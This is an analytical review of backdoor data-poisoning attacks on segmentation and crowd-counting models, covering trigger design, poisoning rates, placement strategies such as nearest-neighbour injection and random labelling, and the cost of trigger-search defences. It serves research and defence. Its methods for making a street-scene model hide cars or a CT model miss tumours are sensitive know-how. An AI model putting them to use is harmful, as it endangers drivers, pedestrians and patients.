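A network can learn this behaviour easily, because once it detects the line it can ignore the rest of the image and output a fixed map. But the attack would be obvious in a moving car, where the segmentation system would suddenly show a different street and keep showing it as the car moved. Li and colleagues object that the method can only manipulate the whole image, while they wanted to change the labels of chosen objects.

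### The attack matrix

In their fine-grained attack, the attacker computes each false map from the true one. The rule is a table of zeros and ones called the attack matrix, $A$, with a row and a column for each of the $K$ classes and exactly one 1 in each row. A 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ means that pixels of true class $i$ get the label $j$. If $y_{rs}$ is the true class of the pixel in row $r$ and column $s$ of the image, its false label is

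$$\hat{y}_{rs} = \arg\max_{k} A_{y_{rs},\,k}$$

This is only a lookup: go to the row for the true class and find the column that holds the 1.

In a sixteen-pixel example image, a person (P) stands in front of a wall (W), with a floor (F) below. A fourth class, palm tree (T), does not occur in the image. The road map also contains sky (S), buildings (B) and road (R).

```
true map     road map     all to wall     person to palm
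W W W W      S S S S      W W W W         W W W W
W P W W      B S S B      W W W W         W T W W
W P W W      B R R B      W W W W         W T W W
F F F F      R R R R      W W W W         F F F F
```

With the classes in the order wall, person, floor, palm, the matrices for the last two maps are

$$A_{\text{all to wall}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad A_{\text{person to palm}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

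The person-to-palm matrix is the same as the identity matrix, which leaves every label unchanged, except in the row for person. Its column for person contains no 1, so no triggered label map contains a person. Li and colleagues call the person-to-palm attack 1-to-1 and the all-to-wall attack N-to-1.

No attack matrix can produce the road map, because a matrix must assign all wall pixels to the same class. The road map turns the wall pixels in the top row into sky and the wall pixel at the left of the second row into a building.

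Li and colleagues count the all-to-wall attack as fine-grained because a matrix describes it. But they also say that a fine-grained attack usually gives different images different false maps, and this one labels every pixel of every triggered image as wall. In that respect it is a constant-map attack, like the road scene. Of their experiments, only person-to-palm tests whether a model can still interpret the scene while the trigger is present.

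### Turning people into palm trees

Li and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of the training images, or about 2,000, for the all-to-wall attack and nearly 20 per cent for person-to-palm. In each attack they tried two kinds of trigger, the black line and a natural object already in the scene, in this case a wall. The natural trigger requires the attacker to alter only the label maps.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent. For the models without a backdoor, it gives the share of pixels whose predicted labels happened to match the attacker's.

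| | DeepLabv3 | DenseASPP | DANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to wall, honest model | 14.8 | 16.8 | 15.3 |
| All to wall, black line | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.2 |
| All to wall, wall as trigger | 62.9 | 50.9 | 71.6 |
| Person to palm, honest model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person to palm, black line | 77.9 | 83.2 | 81.9 |
| Person to palm, wall as trigger | 71.9 | 76.1 | 75.8 |

With the black line, the all-to-wall attack succeeded on nearly every pixel, as the road-map attack had. The person-to-palm attack is harder because the model must first find the person. Models without a backdoor label only about three quarters of pixels correctly on clean images, so some of the failures are probably person pixels that the model would miss with or without the trigger. Gu and colleagues' all-to-all attack on digits had a similar limit.

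*BadNets* had left open whether a trigger could change the output for an object that it does not touch. Li and colleagues changed the labels of people in an image by adding a line at its edge, but did not test how the effect depends on distance from the line. The line is also impractical outside the laboratory, since an attacker would have to edit the image file or interfere with the camera. The attack was much less successful in later tests, with a success rate of only 18 per cent in a comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

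The natural objects worked less well than the line for every attack and model. When grass was the trigger, 63.3 to 70.2 per cent of the pixels matched the road map. Li and colleagues explain that such triggers are harder for networks to memorise. The frequency of walls in the dataset may be a second reason for the low all-to-wall figures. Walls appear in 58 per cent of the ADE20K training images, according to the class frequencies in *objectInfo150.txt*. Li and colleagues poisoned at most about a fifth of the images, so most images with a wall kept their true maps and trained the model not to respond to the trigger.

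For person-to-palm, the researchers poisoned every image that contained both a wall and a person, so no correct label map contradicted the backdoor. The wall was only six or seven points less effective than the line. For grass, the paper's own explanation fits better. Grass appears in 12 per cent of the training images, and they poisoned nearly 10 per cent, so few grass images contradicted the backdoor, yet the success rate stayed at 70 per cent or below.

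A natural trigger also blurs the definition of a clean image, because an ordinary photograph of a lawn activates the grass backdoor. The share of correctly labelled pixels on clean test images fell by 3.6 to 4.1 points in the models with the grass trigger but rose slightly in the models with the black-line trigger. Grass appears in 225 of the 2,000 validation images. If the clean test included these images, and the models output the road scene for them about as often as in the attack test, accuracy would fall by roughly four points. Li and colleagues do not say whether they removed these images, but the models without a backdoor have identical clean scores in the black-line and grass tests, which suggests that both tests used the same images.

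If so, the person-to-palm model with the wall trigger would label many people indoors as palm trees in everyday use. Its clean mIoU was only 0.1 to 0.6 points below the clean mIoU of models without a backdoor. This small gap is weak evidence against the problem, because person is one of 150 classes, and missing every person would lower the mean by at most 0.67 points, apart from any resulting errors in other classes.

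Li and colleagues conclude that their attacks preserve good performance on clean images whatever the trigger. This is too generous to the all-to-wall attack with a wall as the trigger, which lowered mIoU by 3.2 to 3.4 points, or about 9 per cent of the score of models without a backdoor.

### Counting success by the pixel

Li and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of falsely labelled pixels for which the model gives the attacker's label. Pixels that keep their true label in the false map do not count. For a single victim class, Lan and colleagues write this as

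$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N_{\text{victim}}}$$

where $N_{\text{victim}}$ is the number of victim-class pixels in the triggered test images, and $N_{\text{success}}$ is the number of these that the model assigns to the target class. In the sixteen-pixel example, a model that turns one of the two person pixels into palm scores 50 per cent.

A model without a backdoor can still score above zero, because the true class of some pixels happens to match the class at the same position in the road map. Models without a backdoor matched about 9 per cent of the pixels in the black-line test and 13.0 to 13.5 per cent in the grass test. The rate was probably higher in the grass test because photographs with grass are usually taken outdoors and share more sky and road with a street scene than photographs of bedrooms do.

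In the all-to-wall attack, the clean models had success rates between 14.8 and 16.8 per cent. The definition of success rate excludes pixels that really show a wall, because the attacker leaves their labels unchanged. But Li and colleagues report that the success rate in this attack equals the accuracy over all pixels, which implies that they counted the walls. Walls cover 15.8 per cent of the pixels in ADE20K, so recognising walls could account for nearly all of the clean models' score. In the sixteen-pixel example, a perfect clean model would score 10/16, or 62.5 per cent, with walls counted.

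Leaving out the walls would hardly change the figures above 99 per cent, but it matters for the weaker results. Suppose that walls made up 15.8 per cent of the test pixels and DenseASPP labelled all of them correctly. Its success rate with the wall trigger would then fall from 50.9 per cent to

$$\frac{50.9 - 15.8}{100 - 15.8} \approx 42\%$$

If every test image contained a wall, as the trigger requires, the share of wall pixels was probably higher and the corrected rate even lower.

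The problem is much smaller when the attacker changes one class into another that looks different, because almost all of the success rate then comes from the backdoor. The clean models never labelled people as palm trees, and Lan and colleagues measured a rate of 0.13 per cent for cars labelled as road on Cityscapes.

Like mIoU, this success rate favours large objects. Suppose a street image contains one nearby car of 20,000 pixels and ten distant cars of 200 pixels each. A backdoor that hides only the nearby car scores 20,000/22,000, or 91 per cent, although ten of the eleven cars remain visible, while one that hides only the ten distant cars scores 9 per cent. The success rate does not measure which backdoor is more dangerous, since that depends on how the vehicle uses the map.

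The attack's score can also understate the damage. If a model labels half of a person's pixels as palm and the other half as ordinary tree, the attack scores 50 per cent, even though none of the pixels are labelled as a person any more.

### Thousands of false labels in one image

ADE20K's class frequencies allow an estimate of how many false labels one poisoned image contains. People cover 1.6 per cent of all pixels and appear in 5,075 training images, a quarter of the set. If all images are the same size, people therefore cover an average of about 6.4 per cent of the pixels in the images that contain them. A 512 by 512 label map that changes person to palm would then have about 16,700 false labels and 245,000 true ones.

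*ConSeg* (2025), a paper on a later segmentation attack, lists the number of pixels among the reasons why these backdoors are harder to plant than those in classifiers. A successful attack typically has to change the prediction for every pixel of the victim class. In the 2021 results, however, the road-map attack had a higher success rate than the person-to-palm attack, even though it replaced most of the labels in each poisoned image and the person-to-palm attack replaced about one in sixteen. This suggests that the number of pixels alone does not explain the difficulty, which seems to lie in changing some predictions while keeping the others.

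Li and colleagues require that the trigger not significantly reduce accuracy on pixels outside the victim class, a requirement that doesn't apply to a classifier with one output. The 245,000 true labels in a poisoned map help the attacker meet this requirement because they train the model to label those pixels correctly when the trigger is present.

The results on triggered images are consistent with this. The backdoored DeepLabv3 matched the attacker's maps on 74.2 per cent of all pixels. The honest model matched them on 67.5 per cent, partly because it labelled people as people, which counted as an error. Li and colleagues do not report accuracy on the other pixels separately. But if people covered 6.4 per cent of the test pixels, accuracy on the rest would be about 73.9 per cent for the backdoored model and 72.1 per cent for the honest one, so there is no sign that the backdoor reduced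 accuracy there.

The attack barely shows in the mIoU. Measured against the attacker's maps, mIoU was 26.0 per cent for the clean DeepLabv3 and 26.2 per cent for the backdoored one, although the backdoored model labelled 78 per cent of the person pixels as palm.

The poisoning rate, which counts images, is also harder to interpret than for a classifier. In the person-to-palm attack, a rate of 20 per cent corresponds to only about 1.3 per cent of the labels. But if every poisoned image contained a person, Li and colleagues relabelled the people in about four fifths of the training images that had any, which an attacker with access to only a small part of the dataset could not do.

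A change on this scale might show up in a simple count of pixel labels. Real palm trees cover 0.12 per cent of the pixels in ADE20K, so the false palm labels would outnumber the true ones by about ten to one. Someone who knew how common palm trees usually are in such photographs would have reason to look at the data more closely. Relabelling cars as road would be less conspicuous, because road already covers about four times as many pixels as cars.

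### The cost of searching for the trigger

One family of defences for classifiers tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. The best-known method, Neural Cleanse (2019), searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images of other classes to a given target class $t$. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, write the search as

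$$\min_{M,P}\; \mathcal{L}\big(t,\, F((1-M)\cdot x + M\cdot P)\big) + \alpha \|M\|_1$$

over a set of clean images $x$. The pattern $P$ holds the colours of the trigger, and the mask $M$ determines where it appears and how strongly. The first term is small when the model predicts $t$, the second is small when the patch is small, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

Li and colleagues argue that their attacks escape such defences because the search takes too long. They estimate that the fine-grained attack requires on the order of $K^2$ searches, since the defender knows neither the victim class nor the target class. A constant map on an image of $W \times H$ pixels requires, by their count, $K^{W\times H}$ searches, one for each possible map. They left testing this for future work.

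The second number, the count of possible maps, is about 33 trillion even in the sixteen-pixel example with seven classes. A defender can avoid guessing the whole map because the trigger fixes the output at every pixel, and therefore in any small region the defender chooses. For one such region, the defender could search for a small pattern that makes the model label it as class 1 in every image, then for a pattern that makes it class 2, and so on. That takes $K$ searches, or 150 on ADE20K. Some of these searches might find patterns that exploit ordinary weaknesses of the model instead of a backdoor.

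The fine-grained attack has $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs of different classes, or 342 for the 19 classes of Cityscapes and 22,350 for the 150 classes of ADE20K. An attack matrix that changes several classes does not require more searches, because each changed row is one of these pairs.

Experience with classifiers gives a rough idea of the time needed. Shen and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a model with 23 classes within 15 hours. With 506 ordered pairs of classes to search, each search must have taken more than 100 seconds on average. At 100 seconds each, the searches would take about nine and a half hours for Cityscapes, which has 19 classes, and 26 days for ADE20K, which has 150. A search on a segmentation model would probably take longer, but the searches are independent, so a defender can run them on many machines at once. The time needed is a serious obstacle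 for ADE20K but hardly prohibitive for Cityscapes.

A defender can also abandon most of the searches early. Shen and colleagues give each candidate pair two short rounds of optimisation, then spend the remaining time mainly on pairs whose patterns are small and shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so a pair that starts badly can still get another turn. On classifiers from the TrojAI programme, this was faster and more accurate than Neural Cleanse. For segmentation, *RePAIR* (Brosch and Maag, 2026) uses the model's internal features instead of a trigger search to score all ordered class pairs, but it was tested only on Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC, which have far fewer classes than ADE20K.

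## 2022 to 2024: where the patch sits and how far its influence reaches

When the training data includes label maps, an attacker must decide how to label the pixels under the patch, a choice that doesn't arise in poisoning a classifier. An attacker who pastes a picture onto pavement, for example, can leave the area labelled as pavement or give it the target class. The attacker must also choose whether to put the patch on the victim object or somewhere else. A patch placed elsewhere works only if it can change predictions for pixels it does not cover. The black line that Li and colleagues used in 2021 did this from the edge of the image, but they always kept it in the same place.

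### A trigger without a position

One way to avoid these choices is to change every pixel slightly. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021) developed such a trigger for medical images in *FIBA*. They argue that ordinary triggers spoil the content of the pixels they alter, so the image no longer matches its label map. A classifier tolerates this because its label describes the whole image.

Their method uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes the position of its crests. Shapes and edges depend mostly on the phases. The attacker takes an unrelated photograph $t$ and mixes some of its amplitudes into those of the medical image $x$:

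$$A' = \begin{cases}(1-\alpha)A_x + \alpha A_t & \text{for low frequencies} \\ A_x & \text{for all others}\end{cases}$$

The attacker then combines $A'$ with the original phases of $x$ and reverses the transform. The result looks like the original scan with slightly different shading, and every structure still matches its position in the label map. In the experiments, the low frequencies made up about 4 per cent of all the waves.

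Photographs other than the trigger can have similar amplitudes and might activate the backdoor by accident. Feng and colleagues therefore also trained the model on correctly labelled images mixed with other photographs. In a skin-lesion classification test, this reduced the rate at which the wrong photographs activated the backdoor from 83 to 7 per cent.

For segmentation, they used CT scans from 210 kidney cases, with a poisoning rate of 30 per cent, and tried to make the model label tumours as healthy kidney. The table compares their trigger with three from work on classifiers. The figures are percentages, ± the standard deviation over three training runs.

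| Trigger | Success on skin-lesion classifier | Tumour pixels labelled as kidney | Tumour IoU on triggered scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patch, 6×6 pixels (BadNets) | 99.9 | 59.0 ± 18.1 | 34.4 |
| Faint photograph over the whole image | 99.9 | 67.6 ± 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 99.4 | 21.7 ± 10.2 | 49.8 |
| Mixed amplitudes (FIBA) | 99.5 | 71.4 ± 4.9 | 21.0 |

All four triggers worked almost perfectly on the classifier, but their results on segmentation differed widely. Warping's failure fits the explanation best, because warping moves tissue away from its labels. The warping model's tumour IoU fell only from 53.1 to 49.8 per cent when the trigger was present, so ordinary mistakes probably account for most of its 21.7 per cent success rate.

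The white patch is weaker evidence because it covers only 36 pixels, so it cannot have spoiled the content of many others, and because its results varied by more than the gap between it and FIBA. The faint photograph, which also alters every pixel, was less than four points behind FIBA. Stronger mixing raised FIBA's success rate to 78.2 per cent at $\alpha = 0.4$, but unnatural shadows appeared in the scans once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.2.

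FIBA requires access to the image file, because a change in amplitudes can't be printed and placed in a scene. An attacker who wants to fool a camera in the street still needs a patch and a place to put it.

### A picture that is not on the car

Lan and colleagues designed their Influencer Backdoor Attack (IBA) around what such an attacker can do. The trigger is a picture anyone can print, in this case Hello Kitty. It may appear anywhere except on the victim, because an attacker can rarely control where a moving car will be relative to a sign or wall. The attacker can alter training data but not the training process.

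In the main experiments, the attack is meant to make the model label cars as road. Lan and colleagues reduced the Cityscapes images to 1,024 by 512 pixels and pasted in a patch, a picture 55 pixels square that covers about 0.6 per cent of the image. They kept the patch within a single object or region and changed only the cars' labels. In the example below, the patch (\*) lies on pavement (P), in a scene with buildings (B), road (R) and a car (C).

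```
image            true map         false map
B B B B B B      B B B B B B      B B B B B B
B C C B B B      B C C B B B      B R R B B B
R C C R R R      R C C R R R      R R R R R R
P P P P * P      P P P P P P      P P P P P P
```

The pixels under the patch are still labelled as pavement, so training teaches the model to treat the patch as part of whatever surface it lies on. Training also teaches the model to label cars elsewhere in the image as road, which is possible only through context aggregation.

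Lan and colleagues' baseline attack, which places the patch at random, had a success rate of 93 per cent on DeepLabv3 when they poisoned a fifth of the training images. The choice of picture made little difference. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, the success rate was 62.1 per cent with Hello Kitty, 65.3 with an apple logo and 63.5 with a conference logo. The black line of 2021 reached only 35.4 per cent in the same test, although it covers nearly three times as many pixels.

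Patch size mattered more. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, patches of 25 by 25 pixels or less had a success rate below 1 per cent, while a patch of 55 by 55 reached 73 per cent. The rate fell to 39 per cent at 80 by 80 because many images had no single region large enough for the patch, and Lan and colleagues left those images unpoisoned. When they allowed the patch to go anywhere in such images, the success rate rose to 85 per cent at 80 by 80 and 94 per cent at 105 by 105. The largest patch also lowered clean mIoU to 68.2 per cent, about five points below that of the 55-pixel patch.

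The attack also works on background regions such as pavement and buildings. At a poisoning rate of 15 per cent, it made the model label 93 per cent of pavement pixels as road and 92 per cent of building pixels as sky, compared with 82 per cent of car pixels and 64 per cent of rider pixels labelled as road. Lan and colleagues suggest that buildings are easy to turn into sky because the two are often adjacent.

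### Placing the patch close, and adding random labels

Random placement needs many poisoned images, so Lan and colleagues developed two ways to strengthen the attack. In nearest-neighbour injection, the attacker places the patch as close as possible to the victim in each poisoned training image. If $T_c$ is the centre of the patch and $V$ the set of victim pixels, the distance is

$$D = \min_{p \in V} \lVert T_c - p \rVert_2$$

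The attacker calculates $D$ for every permitted position and picks the position with the smallest value, up to a limit of 60 pixels on Cityscapes. The patch's half-width is about 28 pixels, so its edge usually lies close to the car. Since influence fades with distance in a convolutional network, this closeness should make the link between patch and car easier to learn.

The other technique, pixel random labelling, leaves the patch's position random and changes more of the label map. After relabelling the cars, the attacker picks 50,000 other pixels in each poisoned image and gives each one a random class from the same image. Lan and colleagues reason that this forces the model to use information from the whole scene.

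The loss function gives some support to this reasoning. Suppose an image contains $k$ classes and a share $q$ of its labels are random draws from them. For a pixel whose true class is $c$, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is

$$P(m) = \begin{cases} 1-q+q/k & \text{if } m = c \\ q/k & \text{if } m \text{ is another class in the image} \\ 0 & \text{if } m \text{ is absent from the image}\end{cases}$$

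With 50,000 random labels, $q$ is about 9.5 per cent, so in an image with ten classes the best prediction is about 91 per cent for the true class and 1 per cent for each of the other nine. The network cannot identify which pixels have random labels, but it can reduce its loss by detecting which classes occur anywhere in the image. Learning to do this should also make it easier for the network to use a distant patch.

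Other experiments suggest that this is only part of the explanation. When Lan and colleagues gave all the selected pixels one fixed class, or no class, the attack became weaker, which fits their explanation. But random labels from all 19 Cityscapes classes also strengthened the attack once 30,000 pixels were relabeled. With random labels, the best prediction spreads the same small probability over the same classes in every image, so knowing what else is in the scene doesn't help the network. Perhaps random labels also make it rely less on each pixel's own appearance. Lan and colleagues did not directly measure how much context their models used.

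The table shows the attack success rate on DeepLabv3 with Cityscapes, in per cent.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Random placement | Nearest-neighbour injection | Pixel random labelling | Both techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 27.65 | 54.89 | 66.89 | 65.36 |
| 3% | 89 | 43.24 | 65.72 | 85.32 | 86.23 |
| 5% | 149 | 62.13 | 82.45 | 92.46 | 94.18 |
| 10% | 298 | 72.31 | 87.06 | 95.14 | 95.28 |
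| 15% | 446 | 82.33 | 94.57 | 96.12 | 96.19 |
| 20% | 595 | 93.04 | 95.46 | 96.75 | 96.58 |

Both techniques help most when the attacker can alter only a few images. With random labelling, 149 altered images did about as well as 595 without it. On PASCAL VOC, where the attack labels people as background, nearest-neighbour injection showed a sharp threshold, reaching 16 per cent at a poisoning rate of 2 per cent and 84 per cent at 3 per cent.

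But random labelling makes each poisoned image much easier to recognise. Annotators outline whole regions, so a normal label map contains few isolated pixels. A map with 50,000 random labels has specks, such as sky in the road, over almost a tenth of its area. A person would see this at once, and a program could find it by counting pixels whose label differs from all their neighbours' labels. On PASCAL VOC the attacker changes the same number of pixels in much smaller images, typically about 500 by 375 according to Brosch and Maag, so more than a quarter of the labels are random. Lan and colleagues present the lower poisoning rate as an advantage in stealth, but that rate measures how many images are poisoned and doesn't reflect how many labels in each are false.

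Fewer random labels would be less conspicuous but also less effective. On Cityscapes, the success rate kept rising until 50,000 pixels, then levelled off. Above 75,000, the model's accuracy on everything else began to fall.

### How far the influence reaches

In the first version of their paper, in March 2023, Lan and colleagues treated a patch far from the victim as a separate scenario, which they considered more feasible for a real attacker. The final version measures success at four ranges of distance, in pixels from the centre of the patch to the nearest car pixel. These are the success rates for DeepLabv3 at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent:

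| Training method | 0–60 | 60–90 | 90–120 | 120–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 62.1 | 62.1 | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour injection | 82.5 | 57.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| Pixel random labelling | 92.5 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| Both techniques | 94.2 | 60.2 | 53.0 | 46.3 |

The rates in the first column match those in the table by poisoning rate, so the main results apply to a patch close to a car.

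The success rate dropped steeply with distance only when training included nearest-neighbour injection. With random placement, it hardly changed up to 120 pixels, although Lan and colleagues say that the attack becomes harder as the distance grows. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the success rate with nearest-neighbour injection fell from 54.9 per cent in the nearest range to 9.4 per cent in the farthest, where random placement still reached 24.0 per cent. The architecture can evidently carry the patch's influence over these distances, and the loss of range comes from the training images, in which the patch was always beside a car.

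This also helps explain why, beyond 60 pixels, combining the techniques was barely better than nearest-neighbour injection alone. Lan and colleagues suspect that the model learns the link to a nearby patch first and then makes no use of information from farther away. Once the model can predict the false labels from the area next to the car, using the rest of the image would do little to reduce the training loss. Random labels may encourage the model to use the whole scene, but no training image pairs a distant patch with a car labelled as road.

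The test covers only some of the distances that matter in a street scene. Its longest distance, 150 pixels, is about a seventh of the image's width, but a patch at one edge could be several hundred pixels from a car at the other.

An appendix gives similar results for PSPNet, SegFormer and PASCAL VOC, but they add little independent evidence because they agree more closely than separate experiments would be likely to. At the lowest poisoning rate, the ratio of success in the farthest range to success in the nearest range is identical across all five combinations of model and dataset. It is 17.2 per cent for nearest-neighbour injection, 86.9 per cent for random placement and 97.5 per cent for random labelling.

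Lan and colleagues also tried putting the patch on the cars. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, the success rate was 71.9 per cent, almost the same as the 72.3 per cent with the patch elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues later found that placement made a much larger difference to their own car-to-road attack, which worked best with the patch on the car.

### Accuracy on the other pixels

The attack success rate counts only victim pixels, so a model that labels every pixel of every triggered image as road would score 100 per cent on an attack meant to turn only cars into road. Lan and colleagues therefore also report poisoned benign accuracy (PBA), the mIoU on triggered images with the victim pixels left out.

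In the example with the pavement, 20 of the 24 pixels do not belong to the car. A model that outputs the attacker's false map exactly labels all 20 correctly and has a PBA of 100 per cent. A model that labels everything as road scores 0 for building, 0 for pavement and 4/20 for road, so its PBA is about 7 per cent.

This kind of average can still miss local damage. If the model mislabelled every pixel under the patch, only 0.6 per cent of the image would be wrong. PBA also needs to be compared with a clean model's PBA on the same triggered images, because the patch hides part of the scene and the average leaves out one class. In tests by Lan and colleagues, the clean DeepLabv3 had a PBA of 71.4 per cent and the backdoored ones had between 70.5 and 71.4 per cent. The attack therefore appears to do almost no harm to other pixels.

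However, these figures may not be reliable. For random placement and for each technique on its own, the reported PBA is exactly 2.00 points below clean accuracy at all six poisoning rates. This gives 18 identical differences between numbers that should come from separate tests on different images. The PBA figures for DeepLabv3 on PASCAL VOC are also identical to its clean accuracy figures on Cityscapes.

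Brosch and Maag independently tested eight segmentation attacks on DeepLabv3+, including two versions of IBA. The backdoored models averaged 73.3 per cent mIoU on clean images, compared with 78.7 per cent for a model without a backdoor. On triggered images, they averaged 71.1 per cent on pixels outside the victim class. The patch itself therefore did little damage to those pixels, but the backdoors reduced clean accuracy by more than Lan and colleagues' results suggest.

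Their experiments also support the main finding that a patch can affect cars it does not touch. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, nearest-neighbour injection succeeded on 88.6 per cent of car pixels and random labelling on 97.4 per cent, close to the 87.1 and 95.1 per cent that Lan and colleagues report for DeepLabv3. The two studies differ on SegFormer. Lan and colleagues found it the most vulnerable of their three models, with success rates above 95 per cent for both techniques, and attributed this to the transformer's global context. Brosch and Maag measured only 26.4 and 28.7 per cent on a larger version of SegFormer.

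### A printed trigger

Lan and colleagues then tested the attack outdoors. They printed Hello Kitty on a sheet 84 centimetres square, placed it on roads, trees and posts, and filmed each scene with and without it. They took 265 frames from these videos and ran them through models they had trained on digitally edited Cityscapes images, with a poisoning rate of 10 per cent.

| Training method | Success on edited images | Success with the printed sheet | Difference (points) |
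|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 72.3% | 60.2% | 12.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour injection | 87.1% | 63.5% | 23.6 |
| Pixel random labelling | 95.1% | 64.3% | 30.8 |

This is much stronger evidence than the single photograph of a stop sign in *BadNets*. A pattern that the models had only seen pasted in at one fixed size still worked when printed and seen at different angles and in different light. But the two techniques lost most of their advantage. Random labelling was 23 points ahead of random placement on edited images and only 4 points ahead outdoors. The main obstacle outdoors may have been recognising the printed pattern at all, which neither technique is meant to help with.

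Lan and colleagues used the output of a DeepLabv3 model without the backdoor, instead of human annotation, as the correct labels in the outdoor test. This probably explains why clean accuracy was about 88 per cent outdoors, compared with 73 per cent on Cityscapes, since the backdoored model was scored on its agreement with another network of the same design. Lan and colleagues do not report how often the model without the backdoor labels cars as road when the sheet is in view. That rate was close to zero on Cityscapes images with the digital patch, so the backdoor is likely to account for most of the effect outdoors too.

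The number of frames also overstates the variety of the test, because frames from one video can be nearly identical. Lan and colleagues do not give the number of separate scenes or the distances between the sheet and the cars. A sheet of this size is easy to print, but anyone walking past would notice it.

### A patch that selects its victim

*Object-free backdoor attack and defense on semantic segmentation* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2023) puts the patch on the victim instead. Its Object-Free Backdoor Attack (OFBA) fixes the target class but not the victim class. If the target is road, a patch on a car or a pedestrian makes the model label that object as road. The attacker can therefore choose the victim once the model is in use, whereas IBA fixes the victim class during training. No single attack matrix describes OFBA, because the class to be replaced depends on where the patch lies.

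Brosch and Maag describe the trigger as a black-and-white checkerboard of 29 by 29 pixels with a visibility of 0.4, so the object beneath it shows through. The patch lies entirely within one object, and the attacker varies the object and the patch's position across training images. Otherwise the model might learn to respond to the checkerboard only on cars, or only in one part of the image.

In OFBA, the whole object gets the target label, including the pixels under the patch, which keep their true label in IBA. An OFBA model can therefore learn a direct association between the checkerboard and the target class, but it must still extend the false label to the object's outline and stop there. In IBA, the patch has to affect the labels of another object elsewhere in the scene.

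A patch on the object is harder to use in the street. Abbasi and colleagues classify the OFBA trigger as digital, and Lan and colleagues argue that an attacker can rarely attach anything to the cars or people that should disappear. But an attacker who owns the car could attach a patch to it, and would not need to hide any other class. With IBA, by contrast, a single picture on a wall is meant to hide every car in view.

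The checkerboard is small and partly transparent, but it is only modestly stealthier than Hello Kitty. Zhang and colleagues compared poisoned images with their originals using PSNR, where a higher score means a closer match. OFBA scored 28.5 decibels and IBA 24.5, so the average squared difference was about 2.5 times as large with IBA's Hello Kitty trigger. On SSIM, which compares local structure, IBA was slightly closer to the originals, with 0.99 against 0.96 for OFBA.

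OFBA had a lower success rate than IBA in most tests on driving scenes. Lan and colleagues measured 60.1 per cent for OFBA on DeepLabv3, at a stated poisoning rate of 10 per cent. They compared this with IBA results of 62.1 to 92.5 per cent, but those match their own figures for a 5 per cent rate, so the gap at equal rates was probably wider. Brosch and Maag measured 60.8 per cent for OFBA on DeepLabv3+, and Zhang and colleagues measured 78.6 per cent, compared with 83.1 per cent for IBA.

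The position of the patch is unlikely to be the main reason, since Lan and colleagues reached 71.9 per cent with a Hello Kitty trigger on the cars. OFBA has a harder task because, if the attacker spreads the poisoned images over many victim classes, only some of those images have a car relabelled as road. A test that scores only cars also leaves out the other classes OFBA can hide.

The order was reversed on PASCAL VOC. When Brosch and Maag attacked DeepLabv3+ to make it label people as background, OFBA succeeded on 99.7 per cent of the pixels, while the two versions of IBA succeeded on 12 and 15 per cent. The IBA patch in that test was only 15 pixels wide, about half the width of the checkerboard.

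## 2022 to 2026: maps of numbers, from crowd density to depth

Some dense prediction models output a quantity at each pixel, such as a distance, so an attacker has no target class to switch to. A half-learned backdoor also behaves differently in these models. Suppose that many training images show a car 20 metres away with the patch on it, and that the attacker has falsified the car's labels in 40 per cent of them. If the model classifies pixels and the false label is "road", the lowest loss comes from a probability of 0.6 for car and 0.4 for road, and the output is still "car". If the model predicts depth, the false label is 60 metres and the loss is the squared error, the best prediction is the average:

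$$0.6 \times 20 + 0.4 \times 60 = 36 \text{ metres}$$

The attack has moved the output part of the way, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as success.

Backdoors in models with numerical outputs date back to at least 2021, when Li, Kesidis and colleagues planted one in a model that prices financial derivatives (*Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression*). Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, point out that a continuous output has infinitely many possible targets, so a defender cannot test them one by one as Neural Cleanse tests classes. They replace the success rate with the attack error, the average distance between the model's output and the attacker's chosen value. This suits their models, which output a few numbers per image, such as the direction of a person's gaze, but in a map the attacker's chosen value usually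 depends on the scene.

### Crowd counting

A crowd-counting model outputs a density map whose values add up to the estimated number of people. To make the correct map for a training image, annotators put a dot on each head, and a program spreads each dot into a small bell-shaped bump with a sum of one. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting*, studied an attacker who can only alter training data. The attacker picks a ratio $\rho$ between the false count and the true one, and there are three ways to build the false map:

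- For $\rho$ below 1, delete dots at random until a share $\rho$ of them is left.
- For $\rho$ between 1 and 2, add dots close to existing heads, within half the average distance to the three nearest neighbours.
- For $\rho$ of 2 or more, multiply the finished density map by $\rho$.

The new dots are placed inside the crowd, where an extra head is plausible. Multiplying the density map makes each head count as two or more people.

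Random deletion works because of the averaging described above. Take a row of seven pixels with two heads, and let the attacker delete one of them:

```
true map          0.25  0.50  0.25  0  0.25  0.50  0.25   sum 2
right head gone   0.25  0.50  0.25  0  0     0     0      sum 1
left head gone    0     0     0     0  0.25  0.50  0.25   sum 1
average           0.125 0.25  0.125 0  0.125 0.25  0.125  sum 1
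```

The network cannot predict which head the attacker will delete, so the last row is the output with the lowest squared error. It shows both heads at half strength, and its sum is the false count.

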